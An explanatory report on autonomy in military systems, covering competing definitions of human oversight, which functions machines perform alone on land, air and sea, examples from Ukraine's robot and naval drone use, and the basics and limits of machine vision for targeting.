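# Military functions that machines can perform without human oversight using voice, facial recognition and vision

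## What counts as acting without human oversight?

Military autonomy is the ability of a machine to perform a task in war, such as steering a boat, following a truck with a camera or firing at an incoming missile, without a person controlling it. Armed forces had such machines long before recent advances in artificial intelligence. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, cited an estimate that 89 countries operated automatic air defences, which had been in service for more than 20 years. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it), dates from the early 1990s and homes in on enemy radars. Newer machines can also use image, face and speech recognition to respond to the shape of a tank, one person's features or a spoken order.

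Whether such a machine acts without human oversight depends on which of its tasks is being considered and when a person last had a chance to intervene. Governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define acting without oversight differently.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) describes autonomous systems as ones that can "sense, decide, and act" with some independence. Sensors such as cameras, microphones, radar or heat detectors collect data about the surroundings. Software compares the data with a stored rule or a learned pattern and chooses a response. Motors, rudders or a weapon carry out the response, then the sensors detect what has changed and the cycle repeats. A remotely operated machine follows the same cycle, except that an operator watches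 the camera picture on a screen and chooses the response.

Machine vision software finds and labels objects in images, such as a truck moving left. Facial recognition compares a face in an image with stored faces and reports which known person, if any, it most resembles. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text that other software can treat as an order, so it mainly affects how people instruct a machine.

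"Decide" is a loose word for what the software does. The ICRC, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but holds that a human always takes the decision to launch a weapon and attack. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the ICRC found that most existing autonomous weapons run on simple fixed rules, with no machine learning, so it treats "automated" and "autonomous" as interchangeable in its legal analysis. British defence scientists, followed by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, call a system automated if it performs set tasks within limits that people have fixed, and autonomous if it uses AI to choose its own course of action and can respond to situations it was not programmed for. A ship's gun that fires at anything small, fast and inbound would be automated under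 the British definition but autonomous under the American and ICRC ones.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

A drone may navigate alone while a person chooses its target. In 2022 the MQ-9 Reaper was the only armed drone in British service that could fly autonomously, but that ability did not determine who fired its missiles. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported that armed forces did not let uncrewed offensive weapons make firing decisions without human authorisation, except in rare and contested cases. A moored mine, by contrast, cannot travel, but its sensor alone determines what sets it off. It therefore makes more sense to describe individual functions as autonomous than whole machines. An autonomous function is a single task that a machine performs without human input during that task.

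The two functions that matter most in the legal debate are selecting a target and attacking it, which diplomats call the critical functions. In its 2019 report the ICRC counted searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection, and any use of force to neutralise, damage or destroy as attack. A machine can perform one without the other. For example, some countries have sentry guns that find and select people at a border on their own but need a person to verify the target and authorise the shot. The same report cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 of them could both select and attack targets without a person. Another 50 recognised targets automatically but only helped an operator decide whether to attack.

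### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, and nobody can approve the target or stop the attack.

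The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the US Department of Defense's categories. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, and "full autonomy" means the human is out of the loop. The categories overlap because the department treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon it calls autonomous may still have a human watching it.

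A supervisor on the loop must understand the situation, have enough time to step in, and have a working means of doing so, such as a radio link or a physical switch. The ICRC lists all three as requirements. If jamming cuts the link to a drone and the software doesn't break off the attack by itself, the supervisor is no longer on the loop, even if the manual describes the drone as supervised.

The operator's role can also depend on orders. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, the drones can run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, armed forces are using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous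 one, and a change of policy could let it operate autonomously with little change to the aircraft.

### Oversight before launch and during the mission

The loop phrases describe human control during the mission, but people also exercise control earlier, when they choose the area, the time and the type of target. For example, a commander might send a weapon to look for radars along one stretch of coast for one hour. Nobody approves the strike itself, and the commander does not know which radar the weapon will hit or exactly when. People who describe a weapon as acting without human oversight nearly always mean that nobody oversees it during the mission. Every weapon still depends on some human choices, since somebody has to build it and switch it on.

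How far the earlier choices can replace the later ones is disputed. The UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) treats human involvement as spread over a system's whole life, from testing and training before use, to setting parameters and monitoring during use, to investigations and updates afterwards. It would allow more autonomy in a battle at sea, or against fast air attack, than in a city. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a force employs a weapon. The policy does not require manual control. Türkiye took a similar position in UN talks, according to a United Nations transcript. It wants to allow functions that a machine performs within mission limits a human has already authorised.

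*Operationalising human control*, an article on the website Grounded Curiosity, takes the opposite view, that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. The disagreement is about how much can change between the order and the strike. The ICRC grants that limits on task, area and time make the outcome easier to foresee, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A weapon sent against the bus on the earlier information would hit the civilians. Such a change is much more likely during several hours over a town than during ten minutes over open sea.

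### The American, Red Cross and British definitions

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated", can select and engage targets with no further action by "an operator". The 2012 version, which many writers still quote, says "a human operator", but the meaning is the same because the current glossary defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not.

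The Department of Defense uses the directive to decide which weapons need special internal approval, and its scope reflects that purpose. The directive excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. A White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, but the department does not appear to have published one.

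The 2025 definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is also based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings trigger the use of force when they match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature, or speed of a type of military vehicle. The definition covers mines, ships' close-in guns, systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming projectiles, and some loitering munitions. It excludes software that advises commanders and weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined. The ICRC's 2026 version adopts the phrase "once activated" and is worded much like the American text.

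*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets is part of the weapon, even when the drone that delivers the explosive is simple. The argument has some merit, because a person who approves every target on a machine's list has not searched for those targets. But it would extend the term from a device to a whole command network, which neither official definition does.

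**United Kingdom.** Britain has no official definition of autonomous weapons. A military doctrine, since withdrawn, described fully autonomous weapons as "machines with the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could choose a course of action without human oversight. Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords committee, objected that this set a very high, perhaps unattainable, bar and differed from other states' usage. Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, observed that it would cover only weapons controlled by highly sophisticated future AI, whereas broader definitions cover weapons that already exist. The definition used affects what a government can truthfully say about its weapons. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, a minister states that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and does not intend to develop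 them. Yet the UK operates the Phalanx, a close-in gun of the type the ICRC counts as autonomous.

The Lords committee proposed a replacement in December 2023. It would call a system "fully" autonomous if, after a person switches it on, it can identify, choose and attack targets with "lethal force" and needs no more human input. A "partially" autonomous system would have some degree of autonomy in the critical functions. The UK Government declined to adopt it in February 2024. It feared that campaigners and other states would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It also objected that the wording describes what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it, and so might cover weapons that never act autonomously in practice, a concern that the Altius drones show is real.

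States are negotiating a common description under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by a group of government experts, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target". An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists "identify" among the most debated issues of the session. Read literally, the new wording covers fewer weapons, because it excludes those that engage a target without identifying it, such as contact mines, which engage whatever touches them.

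### Five devices

The table applies the definitions to five devices. For Britain, it uses the Lords committee's proposal, which the government has not adopted. The withdrawn British doctrine would have covered none of the five.

| Device | Place of the person | US directive | ICRC | Lords proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | Out of the loop | Outside its scope | Autonomous | Unclear for simple mines |
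| Ship's gun in automatic mode | On the loop | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Fully autonomous, if destroying a missile is "lethal force" |
| Remotely piloted drone | In the loop | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not fully autonomous |
| Drone with terminal guidance | In the loop when choosing the target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Partially autonomous |
| Drone told to search an area for a type of target | Out of the loop, or on it while a link holds | Autonomous | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |

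Definitions disagree most clearly about mines. A mine fits the wording of the American definition because it needs no human action once someone has armed it, but the directive containing that definition does not apply to mines. The ICRC calls mines unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

The American definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depend on who selects the target, so a semi-autonomous weapon can have less live oversight than an autonomous one. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target, usually one a person has chosen. If a person chose the target, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if the radio link fails during the dive and nobody can call it back. The ship's gun counts as autonomous because it selects its own targets, although a sailor can stop it at any moment.

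Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, when no operator can see what the seeker detects. The Department of Defense still classifies them as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile as well as on how the missile works.

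Whether a searching drone is autonomous also depends on its orders. Britain's Dual Mode Brimstone missile, for example, can follow a pre-set program to search a specific area for vehicles and strike them. An order to attack any armoured vehicle in the area would make such a weapon autonomous under the directive, because a class of target is not a specific group. An order to attack one column that a scout has just reported would make it semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a case between the two, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, software is choosing targets from a formation that a person selected, and the directive does not settle which category applies.

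## Which functions could machines perform alone on land, in the air and at sea?

Moving around is the most common function that military machines can perform alone. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) examined 381 military systems, 175 of them armed, for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and sorted their autonomous functions into five groups. They found mobility functions in 277 systems, targeting in 154, intelligence in 56, interoperability (working with other machines or with troops) in 55 and health management (looking after the machine itself) in 42. Many systems appear in more than one group. The counts come from public sources such as news articles and sales brochures, which seldom mention routine functions like fault detection. They give only a rough idea of what exists and don't measure how often anyone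 uses it.

### Five groups of functions

Mobility includes steering, navigating, taking off and landing. In 2017, most machines that could reportedly navigate alone followed coordinates entered by an operator, a method called waypoint navigation. A few could also plan a route. The MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance drone, did so within speed and altitude limits set by a person. Other machines tracked a signal, as a missile does when it homes in on a target, or a ground robot when it follows a soldier wearing a radio beacon. One study cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen found that aircraft had fewer accidents when software handled take-off and landing than when a remote pilot did. Except for missiles, armed forces intended these machines to navigate alone only where no enemy was trying to interfere. Most relied on satellite positioning (GPS), which an enemy can jam or fake. That limit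 has since loosened a little. In 2026, Ukrainian units sent supply robots to the front with software driving most of the route.

Targeting includes finding and identifying targets, ranking them and attacking one. Software for recognising targets dates from the 1970s. In the weapons that SIPRI surveyed, it compared sensor readings with a library of stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine, and ignored anything that did not match. It could not learn new signatures after launch. It recognised large military objects well in good weather against a plain background, but made many more false detections in cluttered scenes. At the time of the survey, researchers were still experimenting with machine learning for this purpose. Ukrainian forces now use it in combat. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled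 Autonomous Warfare*, AI helps them to analyse drone footage, recognise and track targets, and guide drones on the last part of a flight, but does not make whole systems autonomous. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones, however, have chosen their own targets in combat.

Intelligence functions collect and sort information. MDARS, a robot built to guard American military warehouses, patrols by itself, detects intruders and gives each intrusion a threat score. A sensor on the PackBot, a small ground robot, works out the direction and distance of gunfire, with a reported accuracy of 94%, and sends them to nearby troops. The ScanEagle drone searches the sea with a camera system that separates water from everything else, so it can find a boat but not tell what kind it is. In 2017 no deployed system could judge from video what a person was trying to do. Since then, software has taken over much of the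 simpler sorting. CSIS estimates that AI replaces 99% of the human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text, but this figure does not measure how often the software is right.

Interoperability was mostly experimental in 2017. In 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 Perdix micro-drones, which flew a surveillance mission as a swarm. In a US Navy exercise that year, 13 uncrewed boats identified, surrounded and harassed a vessel playing the enemy, while one person supervised the fleet. Designers of such groups have to choose how the machines coordinate. A central planner finds a good solution quickly, but it needs a lot of radio capacity and jamming can cut it off from the group. Machines that work out a plan with their neighbours need less capacity but may take longer to settle on one. Machines that only react to each other's movements, like birds in a flock, need no radio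 link between them. Communication with people was also weak. Combat aircraft accepted spoken commands only for minor functions, though developers have since built software for commanding whole fleets by voice.

Health management is the least developed group of functions. Some machines could recharge at a dock or detect basic faults, such as a failed engine or a lost data link, but self-repair existed only in experiments with robots made of interchangeable modules. People still do most of this work in Ukraine. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers beside it, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. A Ukrainian army spokesperson quoted by Small Wars Journal complained that there is never enough battery life or ammunition.

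### The functions by domain

The table grades what machines can do in each domain when nobody steers them or approves their actions. "Routine" means that armed forces regularly use the function without a human decision each time, or keep a weapon ready to work that way. "Shown" means that it has worked in a trial or a single operation. "Possible" means that the components exist, but there is no good public evidence of a machine doing the whole job alone.

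| Function | Land | Air | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a planned route | Routine on mapped sites, shown at the front | Routine | Routine |
| Delivering supplies | Shown, for most of a route | Shown | Shown |
| Evacuating wounded people | Possible | Shown, with a simulated casualty | Possible |
| Patrol and surveillance | Routine at fixed sites | Routine | Routine underwater, shown for groups of boats |
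| Searching for mines | Shown | Shown | Routine |
| Destroying mines | Shown | Possible | Shown |
| Shooting down incoming missiles or shells | Routine | Possible | Routine |
| Attacking equipment that matches a fixed signature | Routine (anti-vehicle mines) | Routine (radar-seeking munitions) | Routine (sea mines) |
| Picking out and attacking people or vehicles from camera images | Possible | Shown | Possible |
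| Coordinating a group | Shown, mainly following a leader | Shown | Shown |
| Recharging or refuelling | Routine at a dock | Shown in flight | Shown |
| Repairing damage | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Each grade applies only to the function in its row. For example, a surveillance drone that flags a boat by itself usually still sends the picture to an analyst.

Autonomous supply is further along than autonomous evacuation. In October 2022 the helicopter maker Sikorsky and DARPA, the US military's research agency, flew a Black Hawk with nobody on board in trials that included carrying blood supplies and a simulated casualty. The US Marine Corps has tested a low-lying cargo boat that follows a programmed route. On land, Ukrainian robots regularly bring back wounded soldiers, but operators drive them. The Ukrainian unit behind one self-driving supply run regards evacuation as the next step,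 according to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026). The site reported in October 2026 that Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade had made the first air evacuation of a wounded soldier from the front by drone. This is not evidence of autonomy, because a pilot on the ground can fly an aircraft that has no crew. Evacuation is also riskier than supply, because a wounded passenger may not survive the wait for help if the robot gets stuck.

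In mine clearance, machines are better at searching than at destroying. Underwater survey vehicles follow a programmed pattern and record the seabed with sonar, and specialists then study the images. Flying drones can photograph minefields, and researchers have tested software that marks mines in the pictures. People normally control the robots that dispose of explosives, but Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an Israeli system, the Counter IED and Mine Suite, that can do everything from detection to destruction by itself. At sea, an uncrewed boat can tow equipment that imitates a ship's noise and magnetic field, so that mines explode behind it without anyone approving each explosion.

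### Why land, air and sea differ

Machines find it harder to travel alone on land than in the air or at sea. Mud, craters, fallen trees and rubble can stop a vehicle, and a camera may not show how deep a puddle is or whether tall grass hides a ditch. People and other vehicles also move unpredictably. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that self-driving ground systems in 2017 relied heavily on maps made in advance, partly because vision software was not good enough to guide them. They could therefore work alone only in already-mapped places that changed little, such as a border fence or the perimeter of a base.

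There are few obstacles above the height of trees and power lines, so an aircraft can make a long flight with just a list of coordinates and a simple way of avoiding collisions. The main constraint, at least for small drones, is weight. A drone has to lift its battery, cameras and computer, and each extra gram shortens the flight. Advanced vision software needs a fast processor, which drains the battery. Designers can leave the processor on the ground and send the video there, but the drone then depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. A ground robot or boat that loses track of its position can stop and wait for a person, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a fallback such as returning to base.

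Boats have open space too, and can carry heavier batteries, engines and computers than small aircraft. On a voyage of days or weeks, however, salt water, waves and worn parts cause faults that nobody is on board to fix. A person can steer a boat on the surface by satellite link, or take over in an emergency, but the link does not work under water because radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater. Sound travels much further but carries little data, and at about 1.5 kilometres per second it takes 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. An operator at that distance would wait 40 seconds between sending a command and hearing the result, which is too long to steer a vehicle around an obstacle. GPS signals do not reach a submerged vehicle either, so it estimates its position from its own movements, and the error grows until it surfaces or recognises a landmark.

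Underwater vehicles need autonomy more than any other kind because they are hard to communicate with. They are well suited to quiet survey missions, but a commander would have trouble approving each attack. Software can navigate surface boats fairly easily, but satellite links work well enough for navies to keep a person in control remotely.

### Older weapons that select their own targets

The weapons that have been selecting and attacking targets on their own the longest do not use machine learning. Each responds to a simple signal that a sensor can measure, usually in a place where few harmless objects would produce the same reading.

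Automatic air defence began with the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War, and the principle has hardly changed. Radar detects an object, and a computer judges whether it is a threat, mainly from its path and speed. The Phalanx, a close-in gun on British, American and other warships, checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship and whether its speed falls within set limits. A missile flying low towards the ship meets these criteria, but an airliner cruising overhead does not. If several threats arrive together, the gun engages the most imminent one first. Longer-range systems add other safeguards. Crews enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and some systems send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer identifies a friendly aircraft, but one that does not answer is not necessarily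 an enemy.

Crews allow these systems to fire by themselves mainly because there is so little time to react. The Rapier, Britain's main air defence missile in 2017, needed six seconds from detecting a target to launching. Crews on American warships reserve the Aegis system's fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen of SIPRI. Location also affects what a gun may shoot at. On a ship, the Phalanx can also engage fast attack boats, but its land version, the Centurion C-RAM, engages only projectiles in the air. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mostly to the greater danger of hitting the wrong thing on land.

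Tank protection systems leave people even less time to intervene. Sensors on the vehicle detect an approaching rocket or missile, and the system fires a projectile or a blast of pellets to destroy or deflect it. By one calculation in the SIPRI study, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile from within 10 metres. Both reaction times are too short for the crew to approve the shot, although soldiers inside can switch the system off. All 17 models that SIPRI identified could complete the whole sequence alone, and the oldest dates from 1978. Even when a system correctly identifies a rocket, its response can endanger people nearby. Many of these systems use explosive rounds, and the US military worried that the blast and fragments could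 hurt soldiers and civilians near the tank.

The Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking munition, is unusual because it searches for its own targets. Its operators choose the area and the kind of radar in advance, and it may have rules for which radar to attack first. Air defence radars are convenient targets because their transmissions can be detected and civilians do not operate them. However, the seeker cannot identify people standing beside the radar. Later Israeli munitions, such as the Harop, have an autonomous mode and a mode in which an operator watches through a camera and can call off the attack until seconds before impact. Operators seem to reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and prefer to supervise attacks on armoured vehicles. Azerbaijan reportedly used the supervised mode when its Harops hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016. The United States, Britain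 and Germany all started work on munitions that would find and attack targets alone, then cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems. The US Air Force was also reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

A sea mine's trigger is not very selective. The simplest mines explode on contact. Others respond to a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes, and some require a combination of these. Such readings can distinguish a large steel ship from a small wooden one, but a merchant ship and a naval transport may be hard to tell apart. Navies have mostly protected civilian ships by choosing where to lay mines and warning shipping to keep out. A more selective type of mine is a seabed capsule that can release a torpedo in response to the sound of a submarine.

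Sentry guns had the least success in operating alone. These gun turrets find people by heat and movement, and in 2017 they were the only weapons known to use target recognition software on people. SIPRI found three models, two South Korean and one Israeli. The South Korean Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight and 2.2 kilometres away at night, but it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to do everything by itself, including warning the person through a loudspeaker. Prospective customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. According to DODAAM, all the users had chosen that mode.

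These choices suggest that buyers cared more about what the weapon was aiming at, and where, than about autonomy itself. They let a machine fire at a fast object heading for a ship, where waiting was dangerous and the signature was distinctive. They kept a person in charge when the target was human, since a person's heat and movement don't show whether an attack is allowed. The argument applies less well to mines, which respond to crude signatures and whose victims have often included civilians. A good safety record in one setting also doesn't transfer to another. A gun set to treat anything fast and inbound as hostile may be safe in open sea but could misidentify aircraft near an airport.

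### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses far more ground robots than the trials in the table might suggest, but people drive most of them. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that the robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, or about 7,300 a month, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. By August the monthly figure had passed 25,000, including supply, evacuation and combat missions, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. War on the Rocks found that the number of units using such robots almost doubled between January and May, from 117 to 230.

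RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) describes the robots as still mostly remotely operated, with autonomy only for specific uses. The operator needs a constant link to the vehicle, and jamming, weather and hills can interrupt radio. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the vehicle's range and can snap on rough ground or in an explosion. Ukrainian crews also use Starlink satellite internet but still need backup radios and airborne relays, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions four out of five robots fail to reach their destination because of Russian drones and difficult terrain.

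Some military robots and drones depend heavily on satellite links. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports that after Russian forces lost access to Starlink, soldiers had to steer their ground robots from close by with handheld consoles. This exposed the people the robots were meant to protect. In October 2026, Zelensky said restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, had stopped 2,000 Ukrainian Bars drones, h.ua reported.

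The best-known combat missions have been uncrewed but not autonomous. In the operation that Zelensky celebrated in April 2026, flying drones and ground robots captured a Russian position without Ukrainian infantry. The Decoder pointed out that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", and that soldiers had manually controlled the ground robots in a comparable attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. LB.ua's *Ударні НРК на фронті* (2026) describes what it calls a fully robotic ground operation a month after the April announcement, in which the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard attacked a squad of Russian soldiers in a house in Kupiansk without using its own infantry. "Fully robotic" here means that no Ukrainian infantry were exposed to enemy fire, and people may still have steered the machines. According to a photo caption in *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026), armed turrets of a type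 that Ukrainian units have used since 2024 have an operator with a tablet, sometimes in a dugout hundreds of metres away.

Software has made the most progress in driving. In October 2026 the Lava regiment sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv region. The robot drove 93% of the way by itself and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres, as 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026) reported. Another robot had already travelled the route and made a three-dimensional model of the ground with a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The supply robot followed this model while its cameras identified the road, the verge and obstacles. The operator could still correct the route and set the speed.

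This is the same reliance on advance mapping that SIPRI described in 2017, but with better cameras. A scanning robot has to get through first, and shelling can change the road before the supply robot follows. The 93% is also far from typical. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's robot battalion, said difficult terrain and barriers limit AI to an average of 20–30% of typical routes, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026). On the October run, the operator took over when the robot reached dense vegetation.

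Lava presented its mission as the first of its kind, but the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore has a rival claim. It says its software drove robots on a 17-hour front-line route with the Achilles brigade (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). In an earlier interview, published on November 11, the company dated its first combat mission to the summer and called it only "maybe" the world's first. Both missions are isolated cases compared with the 25,000 carried out each month, so self-driving at the front counts as "shown" for now.

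Robots with better driving software would still need an operator at first. Kopach wants one person to manage several robots and watch for drones, mines and ambushes instead of steering. The robots would also still be easy to destroy. On active parts of the front, they usually last only three or four missions. Murdoch (2026), in *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, reported that Russian drones and artillery were attacking robots on their way to collect the wounded, which better navigation would not prevent.

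Ukraine has been more cautious about letting ground robots fire by themselves. An official quoted in Small Wars Journal said Ukrainians oppose it because children and elderly people still live in the contested areas. The reasoning resembles that of the sentry gun buyers. A robot that mistakes a resident for a soldier can kill someone, which is a far more serious error than losing a crate of food by taking a wrong turn.

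### Naval drones in the Black Sea

Ukraine's naval drones have forced a much larger fleet onto the defensive, but their success is little evidence of how autonomous they are. In *By sky and sea, Ukraine's drone strikes challenge Russia's grip on Crimea*, Myre (2026) reports that the Ukrainian military said it had hit more than 210 Russian vessels in about a month, over 130 of them in the Sea of Azov and the rest in the Black Sea. The campaign used flying drones as well as boats and underwater vehicles, so the total is not for naval drones alone.

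Drone boats started out mainly as floating bombs that an operator steered into a ship, but they have since taken on other jobs. The Magura V7 weighs about 12 tons, carries 650 kilograms of weapons, has a range of 1,000 kilometres and can take a generator for longer missions, according to StrategyPage's *Sea Drones and the Limits of Military Magic* (2026). Some boats carry anti-aircraft missiles or bring smaller drones closer to their targets, according to Varenikova and Kulish's *Naujas Rusijos siaubas* (2026). In August 2026 a Magura launched small attack drones that reportedly struck equipment at two Russian radar systems in Crimea, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine says its drone boat just hit Russian radar sites*. Carrying a drone on a boat extends the drone's reach but adds a second set of controls, and a person may operate either machine, both or neither.

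News reports often fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from remotely controlled ones. In September 2026, Ukraine claimed that one of its drone boats had destroyed a Russian one with a machine gun. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reported this as a first. *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine* (Cawley, 2026) called both boats autonomous, but also described the gun as a remote weapon turret, which a person aims and fires from elsewhere through a camera. If an operator did so here, the boat, like a remotely piloted aircraft, was not an autonomous weapon.

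Software could plausibly handle much of a sea drone's voyage, because open water suits waypoint navigation, and crews have good reason to use it on trips of several hundred kilometres. The approach to a defended harbour is harder because of nets, patrol boats, civilian vessels and jamming. Ukrainian crews usually steer by satellite link, using live video. If a surface drone loses that link, it must carry on alone, turn back or drift. An underwater drone loses the link when it dives, so it has to navigate by itself even if a person chose its target before launch.

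## What can machine vision do, and where does it fail?

Machine vision can let a drone boat that has lost its satellite link use its own sensors to keep following a ship, find another of the same type or work out its own position. Aircraft and ground robots use the same methods, and jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to want these methods. But the software works badly in poor light, in fog and on objects that differ from its training images. Recognising an object also doesn't show whether attacking it would be lawful.

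### From pixels to labels

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. Modern detection software learns from examples which patterns of numbers go with which objects. People draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label them "truck", "tank" or "person". During training, the software predicts the boxes and labels, and a program adjusts the software's internal settings, often millions of them, to bring the predictions closer to the boxes and labels people supplied. The settings normally stay fixed during a mission, so the software does not learn from the images it processes then.

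CSIS divides target recognition into detection, classification and tracking. Detection scans the image for regions that probably contain something of interest and draws a box around each. Classification labels each box. Many detectors do both in a single calculation. Tracking links the box in one video frame to the box in the next. The software predicts where the object should be from its last position and speed, searches nearby for the best match and then updates the prediction. If a truck passes behind trees, the tracker can keep predicting its position for a moment, but the longer the truck is hidden, the more likely the tracker is to pick up a different truck on the other side.

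In a drone with terminal guidance, the tracking software also steers the drone. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS with a moving truck. The pilot found the truck in the video and flipped a switch. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as it moved. The software didn't need to identify the object as a truck, because the pilot had already chosen it.

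Vision can also replace satellite positioning. The simpler method, visual odometry, measures how far the ground has shifted between camera frames and adds up the movements. The error grows along the way. To correct it, the software compares the camera image with satellite pictures and terrain data that the crew loaded before take-off, and works out the drone's position from matching features such as a road junction or river bend. According to CSIS, some of Ukraine's long-range strike drones navigate this way, on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints.

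Both methods need ground with recognisable features. Visual navigation from the American manufacturer Skydio at first worked only below 30 metres, because images from higher up contained too little usable detail. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Open water and fresh snow have few landmarks at any height.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

A detector gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Suppose a tank detector gives 0.9 to a tank in the open, 0.7 to a combine harvester and 0.6 to a tank under a net. With a threshold of 0.8, it reports only the tank in the open. To find the tank under the net, the developers have to lower the threshold to 0.6 or lower, and the detector will then report the harvester as a tank too.

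Researchers measure this trade-off with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. A higher threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall. Rescuers might choose a low threshold because missing a survivor is worse for them than checking a false alarm. For a weapon that attacks with no human check, a false alarm could mean an attack on the wrong object, so its developers would need a high threshold and have to accept more missed targets.

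A score of 0.7 can be read as a 70% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked the scores against results in similar conditions. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. On the same set of clear images, the best thresholds were 0.96, 0.60 and 0.30, so a score of 0.7 would count as a person for two of the detectors but not for the one with the 0.96 threshold.

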